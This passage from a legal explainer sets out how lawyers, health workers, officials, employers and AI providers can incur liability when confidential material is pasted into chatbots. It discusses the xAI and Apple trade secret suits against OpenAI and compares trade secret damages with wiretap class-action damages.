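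A lawyer can breach the duty of confidentiality by sharing a client's file with even one unauthorized outsider, so the solicitor's position does not depend on the tribunal's view that ChatGPT places documents in the public domain. Which tools count as outsiders depends largely on the contract. Goodwin (2026) interprets the tribunal as distinguishing platforms that retain and use what people upload from those that do not. The judge named Microsoft Copilot as a safe example, but Microsoft offers both consumer and business versions, so a lawyer needs to check which one the firm has.

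In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. States enforce their own versions of these rules, with penalties from a reprimand to disbarment. A client who sues for malpractice must also prove a loss, such as an opponent's use of a document that was no longer privileged.

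Health workers can make their employers liable as well as themselves. US hospitals generally need a special contract before they let an outside company handle patient data for them. Consumer chatbot accounts do not include one, so a nurse who pastes a patient's identifiable test results into a personal account probably causes a violation of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Regulators can fine the hospital, but patients cannot sue under HIPAA.

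California law lets patients claim $1,000 from anyone who negligently releases their medical information, without proving harm. But in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a case about a stolen computer, a state appeals court required evidence that someone had viewed the records. If no person opened the nurse's chat, her patient might have no claim under that law.

In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said that an employee of a doctor's practice had broken the practice's rules by entering patients' medical data into a chatbot. As the GDPR controller, the practice has to report the breach and answer to the regulator.

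### Officials

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to MeriTalk, the documents were sensitive but not classified, and the uploads triggered automated security warnings. The Department of Homeland Security, the parent department of CISA, which defends US federal networks, reviewed whether he had exposed government information. TechRepublic reports in *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* that, under the department's policy, the possible consequences of an exposure range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance.

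CISA said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, although the department prohibited it for most employees. CISA called his use "short-term and limited" and said it ended in mid-July 2025, which conflicts with the timeline that officials gave Politico, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. Permission to use ChatGPT does not necessarily cover uploading every document. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked what the permission covered, which documents he had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

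In late February the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. The move also followed reports that he had failed a polygraph test and wider doubts about his qualifications, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026), so the case is weak evidence that officials are punished for such uploads. The department called the polygraph "unsanctioned", and a senior official praised his work.

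Officials can also face criminal charges that would not apply to a private employee. Mishandling classified documents can be a crime. The Trade Secrets Act, a much older law than the DTSA, also makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison, along with removal from office. Contracting documents often contain bidders' prices, though nobody has reported that Gottumukkala's did. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that private parties, such as bidders, cannot sue under the Act itself.

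### The employer as owner and defendant

Suppose instead that the code belongs to a client who hired the engineer's employer to improve it. The client can sue the employer for breaking their confidentiality agreement, even if the employer had banned chatbots, because the employer made the promise and is normally responsible for whether its staff keep it.

The employer could try to blame a disobedient employee. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not liable for an employee who had published colleagues' payroll data out of spite. That defense would probably not help here, because the engineer pasted the code to finish her employer's work.

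Her employer may also have contributed to the problem. If it expects staff to work at the speed AI allows but gives them no approved tool, some will use their own accounts. Troutman Pepper Locke writes that courts increasingly ask whether a company treated AI tools as a specific disclosure risk, beyond having a general confidentiality policy. The firm cites no ruling decided on that basis. An employer with no AI policy would have a weaker claim against the engineer and a weaker defense against its client.

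These problems give employers a reason to settle quietly. If the company sues the engineer, its clients may learn that it let a secret out, and her lawyer will ask how many managers did the same thing.

### What this means for the provider

An owner who wants a court order or a quick settlement may sue only the user, as West did. The provider might then receive only a request to preserve or produce the chat.

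If the secret is valuable, its owner has good reasons to sue both the user and the provider. Only the provider can delete its copy and stop using it, and only the provider could pay a large award. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees in a single case, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. The case does not concern prompts, but an owner could likewise sue a user and a provider together.

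Suing the engineer could also help the employer prove its case against the provider. The employer might drop its claim against her in exchange for the chat and her testimony that she had no right to share the code. Her evidence wouldn't show that anyone at the provider knew about the secret, though, and she might instead testify that her manager had approved, which would weaken both claims.

If the employer sues only the provider, the provider could try to recover its losses from the engineer under her warranty or, if she used a personal Claude account, her indemnity. But if the provider had to pay $5 million, she could probably repay only a tiny part of it. Bankruptcy can usually cancel a debt for breach of contract, though not one for willful and malicious injury.

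California law requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs, so the engineer could ask her employer to pay whatever she owed the provider. The employer would argue that breaking its confidentiality rules was not part of her job. If that argument failed, the employer would be covering the award it had won from the provider.

The provider would also be suing a customer for an ordinary use of its product, and it might need her as a witness. If it kept using the code after the employer's notice letter, it could not blame her for all the losses, because the later ones would come largely from its own decision. A claim is more likely to be worth the cost when the user is a company with a business account, since the company can afford to pay and has agreed to an indemnity.

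## How does breaking the law differ from being sued?

If the engineer's employer sues the provider over the pasted code, the provider must immediately hire lawyers and preserve records. It becomes liable only if a court finds that it broke the law or a contract. Most US lawsuits settle or end before a court decides that question.

### From a complaint to a verdict

| Stage | What the accuser must show | What the provider may have to reveal |
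|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A good-faith basis for the claim | Nothing |
| Motion to dismiss | Alleged facts that make a violation plausible | Usually nothing |
| Summary judgment | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find a violation | Internal records and sworn testimony |
| Civil trial | That a violation is more likely than not | The evidence itself, mostly in open court |
| Criminal trial | Theft, including intent, beyond a reasonable doubt | Whatever prosecutors obtain by subpoena or search warrant |

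Almost anyone can sue. Filing in federal court costs about $400, and no judge checks the claim first. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs the complaint must have looked into the facts and believe that evidence supports the factual claims or is likely to turn up. A judge can penalize violations, but only after the other side has received the complaint and started paying lawyers.

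Plaintiffs filed 1,552 trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the DTSA took effect, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Some of the growth may have little to do with theft. Attorneys told Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that companies competing for AI engineers use these suits against competitors and former employees. California refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a rival, so trade secret law is one of the few ways left to slow a departing engineer.

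To survive a motion to dismiss in US federal court, a complaint must allege facts that make wrongdoing plausible, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused regional phone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete, mainly because none of them had entered another's territory. The Court answered that each company might have stayed in its own territory for its own reasons, and that the customers needed facts suggesting an agreement. It was concerned that a complaint with few supporting facts could push a defendant to settle just to avoid the cost of discovery. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court extended the test to all federal civil cases. A plaintiff has to show more than a "sheer possibility" of wrongdoing, but not that it was probable.

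The Ninth Circuit added in *In re Century Aluminum* (2013) that when an innocent explanation is equally plausible, the plaintiff must allege facts that tend to rule it out. Judge Rita Lin relied on this rule when she dismissed *xAI v. OpenAI*. The rule would also be a problem for the engineer's employer if its only evidence were that the provider's models improved after the engineer pasted the information. California state courts do not apply the plausibility test, so an owner with few facts to allege may prefer to sue there under state law.

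Surviving a motion to dismiss is weak evidence that the plaintiff is right, because the judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. AppleInsider's *Oppo can't get accusations of Apple Watch trade secret theft dismissed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let Apple continue its case against the phone maker Oppo, which allegedly obtained Apple Watch secrets through an engineer it hired. The judge did not decide whether the engineer took anything.

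Discovery follows, and the provider may have to start it without knowing exactly which secrets are at issue. The Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (August 2025) that the DTSA, unlike California's trade secret law, does not require the owner to describe its secrets in detail before discovery.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Many trade secret claims fail at this stage. Beck Reed Riden points out that even if xAI's complaint had survived, xAI would still have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen material.

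In a civil trial, the jury decides whether a violation is more likely than not. Jurors who think it 60% likely that a reviewer copied the engineer's algorithm into the provider's product should find the provider liable, but they should acquit it of a crime. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the secret's owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The act covers a company that knowingly possesses a stolen secret with that intent, whereas possession alone is not misappropriation under the DTSA. A provider that received a paste it never asked for falls far short of this intent. A convicted company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is more.

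### What it costs to win

Rebecca Trinidad's six-month case against OpenAI shows that even a hopeless claim from a plaintiff without a lawyer can cause a lot of work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, she filed at least nine motions between July and December 2025. She twice asked for a preliminary injunction, sought an emergency order to stop OpenAI's employees and investors from selling shares, asked the court to punish OpenAI when the sale went ahead, and tried to add its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. OpenAI's lawyers had to file at least six responses and motions of their own.

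Being sued by a well-funded plaintiff costs far more. After Lin dismissed xAI's case for the second time in June 2026, OpenAI asked her to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 in legal fees. OpenAI describes that as a conservative share of what it spent, since the request leaves out several people who worked on the case and all of OpenAI's investigation before the lawsuit. Its partners charged up to $1,573 an hour. Even if every hour had cost that much, the request would cover about 660 hours of work on a case that never got past the complaint.

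A dispute that continues into discovery can cost several times more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks $9.8 Million in Legal Fees After Trademark Victory* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked a California court for more than $9.8 million in fees and costs in August 2025, after it sued a company called Open Artificial Intelligence over a trademark and won without a trial. Trademark disputes depend on different evidence, and a winner has good reason to ask for as much as it can, so the two requests give only a rough range of $1 million to $10 million for a large AI company that wins before trial. A small company with cheaper lawyers would spend less.

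Besides costing money, a lawsuit can force a company to reveal private information through discovery. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to give news publishers and authors its internal messages about how it trained its models and why it deleted a library of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she rejected OpenAI's claim that most of the messages were confidential legal advice. Those are copyright cases, but an employer suing over pasted code could ask for similar messages about how the provider selects chats for training.

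Defendants sometimes disclose information by choice. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, OpenAI published its recruiter's emails in its answer to xAI's lawsuit to show that a supposed request for stolen code was a link to a packet about employee benefits.

### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, on July 10, 2026, in the same federal district where Lin had dismissed xAI's case less than a month earlier. Both xAI and Apple alleged that OpenAI had gained secrets by hiring a rival's staff, but Apple's 41-page complaint contains the kind of detail that xAI's lacked.

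| Question | What xAI alleged | What Apple alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI seek the secrets? | It asked a job candidate to present past work | Tan told candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to interviews |
| Did it know they were secret? | A slide carried the word "confidential" | Tan gave recruits an internal Apple document on its checks of departing staff |
| How did the secrets leave? | The candidate described them in a presentation | Liu kept an Apple laptop and downloaded dozens of files while working for OpenAI |
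| Did OpenAI use them? | No facts that the judge accepted | It had an Apple supplier perform Apple's metal-finishing technique |

Beck Reed Riden writes that Apple's lawyers seem to have drafted the complaint with Lin's order in mind. But even specific allegations can be false or describe legal conduct. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple’s Trade-Secret Account* reports that OpenAI denies that Tan asked for Apple's secrets, and that it released records disputing other parts of Apple's account but no messages supporting that denial. Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*, said that hiring many of a rival's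 employees, or coaching them on how to leave, is not illegal in California. OpenAI can also cite *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), in which Apple persuaded a California appeals court that employees may use their own knowledge in a new job.

In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

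On October 13, 2026, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to answer some of Apple's requests for evidence within 14 days, or five days for material they had already collected. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that the order covers copies of devices, documents that guided interviews with Apple candidates, and Liu's messages with a colleague. Apple may also question Tan, Liu, the colleague and company representatives under oath.

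Davila agreed with OpenAI that the requests were broad and would be burdensome. He called its objection that Apple wanted to search through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous". But he accepted that logs and other traces on the devices might disappear. He refused to let Apple see all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries at this stage.

One part of the dispute resembles the engineer's case. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used an Apple trade secret file in March 2026. The defendants' expert reported no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Both statements could be true, and Davila declined to choose between the experts. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that in late October the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment practices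 and its employees' use of devices and tools. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any defendant misappropriated anything.

Apple may also face legal claims. In October, OpenAI told the court that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple says it could not find any confidential OpenAI information. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that the two companies were still partners when Apple sued, since Apple's products include ChatGPT.

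### When a losing plaintiff pays

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The loser usually has to cover only small items such as court fees and transcripts. English and Canadian courts usually order the loser to pay a large part of the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims.

The DTSA makes an exception if the owner brought the claim in bad faith, which a defendant can prove with circumstantial evidence. California's trade secret law has a matching rule. Federal judges in California apply a test with two parts, and the defendant must satisfy both:

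- **The claim was objectively specious,** meaning that it had no real support in the facts or the law.
- **The plaintiff acted in subjective bad faith,** for example by suing to hurt a competitor.

For the first part, OpenAI relies on Lin's reasoning that xAI had at most described passive receipt of its secrets. For the second part, OpenAI says that it wrote to xAI before the lawsuit to ask what evidence it had, and that xAI sued without answering. OpenAI also claims that xAI sued to discourage employees from joining a rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). It points out that Elon Musk posted about the case before OpenAI's lawyers had received a copy. xAI may also have hurt its position by asking, after the first dismissal, to pause the case for six months to look for evidence. Lin refused in March 2026 because xAI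 should have investigated before filing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

xAI has a reasonable reply. It had Xuechen Li's alleged written admission of theft before it sued OpenAI. The Ninth Circuit has also never decided whether a company can acquire a secret by passively receiving it, and a claim that depends on an open legal question is hard to call specious. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) notes that bad faith is a much higher bar than losing twice before the same judge.

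Lin does not appear to have ruled on the request as of December 2026. If the Ninth Circuit revives xAI's case, OpenAI will lose its claim to the fees because it will no longer have won.

Someone like Trinidad is unlikely to pay a large company's legal bill, because a judge may hesitate to order it and she may not have the money. But if a person keeps filing cases that courts call frivolous, as Trinidad has, a judge can require them to get permission before suing again.

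### What a losing provider owes

An employer that wins under the DTSA can recover its actual loss plus any of the provider's gains not already counted in that loss. Alternatively, it can recover a reasonable royalty, roughly what a license would have cost. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can also award exemplary damages of up to twice those damages, plus the employer's legal fees.

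A royalty makes sense when the provider trained on the code but nobody can measure the effect. The employer may have lost no sales, and it may be impossible to tell how much of the provider's gain came from the code rather than the rest of the training data. A judge could then estimate the price the two companies would have agreed on for permission to train on the code.

The court can also order the provider to stop using the secret. Deleting a chat costs almost nothing, but withdrawing a model that has learned the employer's algorithm could cost the provider far more than any damages. An employer that can credibly ask for a withdrawal therefore has a strong position in settlement talks. Judges have discretion, though, and would probably hesitate to take a product away from millions of users because of two hundred lines of code. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Apple is asking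 for nearly all of these remedies in its case against OpenAI, including damages, exemplary damages, legal fees and permanent injunctions.

### One secret or 200,000 users

Damages for a trade secret claim grow with the value of the secret, while damages for a wiretap claim grow with the number of people affected. Suppose the provider's chatbot gives the engineer's algorithm to a competitor, and her employer loses $2 million in sales. The provider gains $500,000 from the algorithm and ignores the employer's notice letter, so the jury finds that it acted willfully and maliciously. The employer spends $3 million on lawyers.

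Suppose the same provider put an advertising company's tracking code on its website, and the code sent that company the contents of chats from 200,000 people in California. They sue together under the state's wiretap law, which sets minimum damages of $5,000 per violation, and each person proves one violation.

| | Trade secret claim | Wiretap class action |
|---|---|---|
| Basic award | $2 million + $0.5 million = $2.5 million | 200,000 × $5,000 = $1 billion |
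| Exemplary damages | Up to 2 × $2.5 million = $5 million | None |
| Legal fees | $3 million | Not counted here |
| Most the provider could owe | $10.5 million | $1 billion |
| Assumed chance of losing | 10% | 2% |
| Average expected award | $1.05 million | $20 million |

The chances of losing are made up, but the comparison does not depend much on them. With only 2,100 users, the class action reaches the trade secret claim's $10.5 million maximum.

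The table also shows why a provider might settle a trade secret claim that it would probably win. If defending the case through trial costs $5 million and the provider has a 10% chance of losing, its expected cost is about $6 million, so paying the employer $2 million would be cheaper. The provider might still refuse, since a reputation for settling weak claims could attract more of them.

Payouts in wiretap cases are usually far below the theoretical total. A court may refuse to let users sue as a group, and OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit class actions. Even a class that wins may not collect the full amount. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company that had made illegal automated calls faced $925 million in minimum damages. The Ninth Circuit held that minimum damages can add up to an unconstitutionally large total, and it sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether these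 did.

Settlements are even lower. Users of Flo, a period-tracking app, sued Google and Meta for collecting their health information. Google agreed to pay $48 million, which would cover the $5,000 minimum for only 9,600 people in a case brought on behalf of millions. Meta went to trial, and in August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that it had violated California's wiretap law. Meta said it would fight the verdict.

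### Exposure without a lawsuit

A provider's business can suffer even without a lawsuit. OpenAI had to answer reporters' questions about how it uses people's prompts after the mathematicians raised doubts about its Navier–Stokes and sofic group results. Such publicity can discourage researchers from using a product even if the company did nothing wrong.

Customers can leave without giving a legal reason. Samsung kept its ban on AI chatbots for about three years in one division, although nobody had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. A customer paying $30 a month for each of 10,000 employees is worth $3.6 million a year. Losing that customer for one year would cost the provider more than the basic award in the trade secret example.

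Regulators can ask questions long before they accuse anyone. A company that receives a subpoena has to search its records and pay lawyers to review them, as it would in discovery. OpenAI was not fined in the Canadian investigation, but it still has to file regular reports. A provider may also have to spend time explaining legal disputes to investors, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important ones.

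### Why a clean record proves little

A provider can break the law without being sued. The engineer's employer may never find out about the paste, or may prefer not to tell its clients. A user with a good claim worth only $100 would struggle to find a lawyer, and if a user won against OpenAI in arbitration, the public usually wouldn't find out.

Winning in court may not show that a developer obeyed the law. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI because xAI had not alleged enough facts, but did not find that OpenAI had never learned xAI's secrets.

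Sometimes a finding comes years after the conduct. The Canadian regulators published their conclusions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after OpenAI had retired both models. Trade secret claims can also come years later, because the DTSA's three-year limit starts when the misuse is discovered. If the provider misuses the engineer's code in 2026 and her employer has no way to learn of it until 2029, the employer can still sue in 2032.
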